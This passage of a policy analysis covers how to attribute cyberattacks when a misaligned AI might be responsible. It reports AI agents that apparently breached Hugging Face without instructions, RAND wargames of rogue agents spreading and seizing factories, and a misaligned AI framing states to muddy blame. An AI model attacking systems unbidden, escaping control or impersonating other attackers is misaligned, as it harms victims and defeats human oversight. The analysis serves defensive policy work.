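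Complete logs help only if someone reads and understands them. In June OpenAI's responders correctly identified the agents behind the port sweep but let the test continue. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and believes the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the agents had done.

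The company with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from it, and outsiders can check only part of what it provides. Wijk and colleagues had access to transcripts that OpenAI had collected, but they did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's own adviser.

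Schneier asked why the US government was not prosecuting OpenAI under the country's main anti-hacking law. He also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A company that feared prosecution or an international crisis would have less reason to contact the victim. If it did, a victim in a rival country might doubt its claim that nobody had ordered the attack.

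OpenAI's conduct is only limited evidence of whether such a company would report an attack it discovered on its own, with no victim already asking questions. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it was trying to get stolen credentials cancelled and had not yet established that its models were behind the breach. By the time it knew they were, Hugging Face knew too, so OpenAI could not realistically have kept quiet.

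## Choosing a response while the culprit is in doubt

Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended. If an attack is killing its citizens, a government may have to act sooner, and the evidence it has by then may point to the wrong culprit or to nobody.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes how players handled such a case in Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Each time, a different group played the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players hear that AI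 agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, the players' plans depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. Wrongly blaming China would therefore direct the response at the wrong country and drive away a partner needed against the real attacker.

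The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would be right whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These steps still have drawbacks, and the players asked for better estimates of the economic side effects of emergency measures. But the case for them doesn't depend on who the culprit is. In July 2026, Hugging Face similarly replaced stolen credentials before it knew who had taken them. In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted China's cooperation and thought a back channel set up beforehand would help.

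The exercises were small, with 50 participants by RAND's count, of whom 17 were current or former officials and the rest analysts. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players held each view. For comparison, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers ten runs of a scenario about biological threats, with 119 participants.

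A bigger limitation is that RAND identified the culprit for the players in the second turn, so nobody knows whether they would have done so themselves. They also had a hint in the first turn, when containing AI agents was already under consideration. In a real crisis, officials might not think of a misaligned AI at all.

RAND Europe's table-top exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), add little on attribution. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France were given a scenario in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The scenario identified the criminals as the culprits, and attribution is not among the main issues or priorities in the published summary. One finding was that the officials had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them,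 and investigators who need provider-side records could be in the same position.

### How much confidence does retaliation need?

Governments risk acting on a mistaken attribution. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, its Defense Department discovered intrusions into military networks. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

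How sure a government should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that retaliating against an innocent suspect costs nine times as much as failing to retaliate against a guilty one. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty. The expected cost of retaliating is 9 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of holding back is p. Retaliation is the better choice when

9 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.9

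In the invented case of group L, taking the clue at face value gives a probability of 99.7 percent, which passes this threshold. Allowing for the possibility that the clue was planted lowers the probability to 69 percent, which does not. At 69 percent, the expected loss is about 2.8 from retaliating and about 0.7 from holding back. Retaliation would then make sense only if a wrongful attack were less than about 2.2 times as bad as wrongful restraint. At 99.7 percent, it would make sense even if a wrongful attack were 340 times as bad.

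The decision depends on how often the rival state plants L's mark. With the other numbers unchanged, L passes the 90 percent threshold only if the rival plants the mark in fewer than about 3.4 percent of its attacks. Nobody could measure that rate accurately enough to justify a war.

Other actions need more or less confidence. The examples in this table are invented, but the percentages follow from the cost ratios.

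| Cost of acting wrongly, relative to wrongly holding back | Confidence needed | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| 1/99 | 1% | Asking an AI company to search its records |
| 1 | 50% | Moving investigators to one line of inquiry |
| 9 | 90% | Retaliating with a cyberattack |
| 99 | 99% | Launching a military strike |

In the invented case, the probability that a misaligned AI carried out the attack was 1.4 percent. That is far too low to treat an AI as the culprit, but high enough to justify asking AI companies to search their records, since a search takes little effort and could settle the question.

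Governments can also wait for more evidence, though this helps only if the evidence could change what they do. In the invented case, examining the mark for signs of forgery would leave either an 81 percent chance that L was responsible or an 88 percent chance that the rival state was. Neither passes the 90 percent threshold, so the examination by itself would not justify retaliating against anyone. If a wrongful attack were only four times as bad as wrongful restraint, the threshold would be 80 percent, and either result could justify retaliation.

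Officials under pressure may not apply any fixed threshold. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In one, a cyberattack cut off power in winter. One security firm blamed Russia, another blamed activists, and the intelligence agencies had not reached a judgement. Some players wanted to accuse Russia and start retaliating anyway, and one said they should be willing to "jump the gun". Others wanted to wait. In a second game, an attack poisoned Chicago's water while China was threatening Taiwan, and the crisis seemed to reduce doubts about who was responsible.

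The Taiwan crisis was a good reason to suspect China more, but an attacker trying to frame China would also choose such a moment. The players were quickest to favour military action in the third game, where the intelligence agencies were highly confident that Iran was responsible. But that attack also killed thousands, and Iran was the weakest opponent, so we cannot tell from the games how much difference the agencies' confidence made. In all three games, the designers had made the suspected state guilty.

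### How suspicion of one actor protects others

Retaliation is also meant to discourage future attacks. Baliga and colleagues modeled this mathematically for cases where the victim can't be sure who attacked. At most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so by weighing what it would gain against the added risk of retaliation. The victim sees an imperfect signal, which represents everything it knows about the attack, and chooses whom to punish, if anyone.

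In the model, the victim gains y by punishing the right attacker and loses 1 − y by punishing the wrong one. It therefore retaliates when its confidence is above 1 − y. If y is 0.1, it gains 0.1 when right and loses 0.9 when wrong, so it needs 90 percent confidence, as in the earlier calculation.

The victim's confidence about who attacked depends partly on how often it expects each suspect to attack. If North Korea becomes more aggressive, for example, an ambiguous attack looks more likely to be North Korean and less likely to be Russian. Russia then faces less risk of retaliation and attacks more. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country whose first instinct was always to retaliate against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

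By the same reasoning, Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, a forger will more often imitate attackers that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. An attack that seems to come from such an attacker casts little suspicion on anyone else. They assume that the forger only wants to avoid retaliation, so their result leaves out the harm a war between states might do to a misaligned AI.

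### When better attribution makes deterrence worse

In the model, improving attribution by reducing false alarms always helps, because each remaining alarm becomes more convincing. Detecting more attacks also always helps if the victim can identify the attackers, but it can make things worse if the victim can't.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. The numbers are invented. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure. Israel and Saudi Arabia get equally many opportunities, and they attack in 80 and 50 percent of them respectively. Iran misses a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, but half of the Saudi attacks it detects also look Israeli. The probability that an Israeli-looking attack really came from Israel is

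(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 76 percent

An attack that looks Saudi can only be Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases, which is why neither country attacks at every opportunity.

Now suppose Iran starts detecting the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. The probability that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi drops from 100 to 38 percent, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating for those too, and Israel also begins attacking at every opportunity, so Iran no longer punishes any attacks even though it detects more of them.

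Seeking near-certainty can also backfire. If the United States discovers code that only North Korea uses, an apparent North Korean attack without that code looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to retaliate. In the paper's example, North Korea then attacks in a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. Provider-side records could have a similar effect. If governments come to expect them in every case, their absence might seem to clear an attacker who had run a downloadable model on its own computers.

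Governments can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, the researchers advise them to retaliate aggressively when the attacker is clear and hold back when it isn't. The researchers also recommend directing additional threats at the adversaries that threats are most likely to influence, who may not be the most aggressive.

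The model assumes that attackers know how good the victim's information is. Baliga and colleagues argue that attackers with only a rough idea would behave similarly. But an article in War on the Rocks points out that secrecy pervades cyber operations, and that states often can't tell what an adversary can do or what an intrusion is for. Attackers might therefore miss or misread the policy changes that they respond to so precisely in the model.

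### A suspect that retaliation cannot deter

A misaligned AI might ignore retaliation, because it has no territory to bomb or economy to sanction. Baliga and colleagues do not discuss a suspect like this, so any claim about how it would affect deterrence is an inference from their model.

A misaligned AI posing as other attackers would mainly protect the other suspects. Suppose that victims retaliate only when they are more than 90 percent confident of the culprit, and that state A carries out 95 of the 100 attacks a year that look like its work. An AI then adds six attacks that look the same. State A's share falls to 95 out of 106, just under 90 percent, so the victims stop retaliating. State A could then increase its own attacks to 99 a year without its share rising above 90 percent. The effect depends on what the victims believe, so state A would benefit just as much if they only imagined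 that the AI existed.

If the culprit is a misaligned AI, threatening it would achieve nothing, and governments would have to find it and stop it. They could still threaten the people whose carelessness might let such an AI loose, but it is unclear whether the law allows this. After the July intrusion, Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* described responsibility for an AI that acts on its own as an untested legal question.

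The model also implies that if a victim detects some attacks but can't identify the attacker well enough to retaliate, it would deter its other adversaries better by not detecting those attacks at all, because ambiguous attacks by one adversary make the others' attacks harder to attribute. Acting on this would be dangerous when the attacker might be an AI, because a government that stopped looking for ambiguous attacks could miss the AI while there was still time to shut it down.

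A better chance of detection might still deter an AI that its developer can shut down, even if nobody can retaliate against it.

### Wording an uncertain finding

Decision-makers need to know how strong a finding is and what it depends on. In 2009 researchers investigated GhostNet, a spying network based in China that had infiltrated government and commercial computers around the world. Their report, quoted by Baliga and colleagues, gave "several possibilities for attribution", including the Chinese government and a different state that had operated from China, perhaps to mislead observers.

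Naming the alternatives is a good start, but readers also need to know how likely each one is and what could decide between them. Britain's statement on the Olympics attack put a number beside its words, so that readers did not have to guess what they meant. A finding in the invented case might read:

> Group L probably carried out this intrusion (about 69 percent). The main evidence is an encryption routine that researchers have otherwise seen only in L's malware, though another attacker could have copied it. A rival state posing as L is a serious alternative (about 29 percent). Criminals and an AI acting without human orders are both unlikely (1 to 2 percent each), but investigators have not yet asked AI and cloud companies for their records. These figures assume that the rival state plants L's routine in a fifth of its attacks. The probability that L is responsible would rise to 87 percent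 if that rate were 5 percent, and fall to 48 percent if it were 50 percent. Proof that someone forged the routine would make the rival state the main suspect. Intercepted messages in which L planned the attack would greatly strengthen the case against L. An AI company's records of agents attacking without instructions would point to an AI.

From this wording, officials can see that the finding falls short of a 90 percent threshold at every planting rate in the stated range, and investigators can see what to look for next. US government investigators could not call this finding high confidence under the standard they use, because a viable alternative remains.

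In a real investigation, investigators should assess the machine, the operator and the sponsor separately. If an AI agent was involved, they should give one probability that it carried out the attack and another that a person ordered it. Players in RAND's game also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI was intentional or accidental.

### Would the AI hypothesis give guilty states an alibi?

A state behind an attack could point to the line about an AI and claim that investigators had admitted the state might be innocent. States already use uncertainty this way. After Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for the espionage campaign it detected in 2025, China denied responsibility. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a spokesman at China's Washington embassy said that tracing cyberattacks was complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China.

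The deterrence model gives this worry some support, because any additional suspect makes the existing ones look less guilty, by an amount that depends on the probability investigators give the AI. In the invented case, removing the AI from the list would raise the probability that L was responsible from 68.7 to 69.7 percent. L is protected mainly by the chance that a rival state framed it, which would exist without any AI. If investigators had given the AI an initial probability of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the probability that L was responsible would be about 60 percent, and the excuse would be stronger. Stating a probability therefore limits the excuse better than saying vaguely that an AI "cannot be ruled out".

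Leaving a misaligned AI off the list of suspects would not stop a guilty state from blaming one, and could be disastrous if an AI was responsible. In RAND's scenario, officials who left it off might mobilise against China when they needed China's help.

Investigators can also check some versions of the excuse. A state that says it lost control of its own agents should have their instructions and logs, as OpenAI did after the July intrusion. Suppose an innocent state would show these to outside investigators half the time, and a guilty one only 5 percent of the time. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. This is modest evidence, because innocent states also keep secrets. Cooperation would multiply the odds of innocence by ten, though a guilty state might forge the logs. If a state instead blames someone else's unknown AI, it has no such records, and investigators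 would have to look for them at AI and cloud companies.

Losing control of an agent might not be a full defence. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that when AI causes harm, the law should look at effects, causation and what a state could reasonably have foreseen, because intentions may be impossible to establish. Most players in the games Harding describes also thought the attacker's intent did not matter. Under such a rule, a state would gain less by calling a deliberate attack an accident. But if governments punished accidents as severely as attacks, a state that really had lost control of an agent would have little reason to warn anyone. A lighter penalty for states that warn others promptly and open their records would preserve some incentive to come forward.
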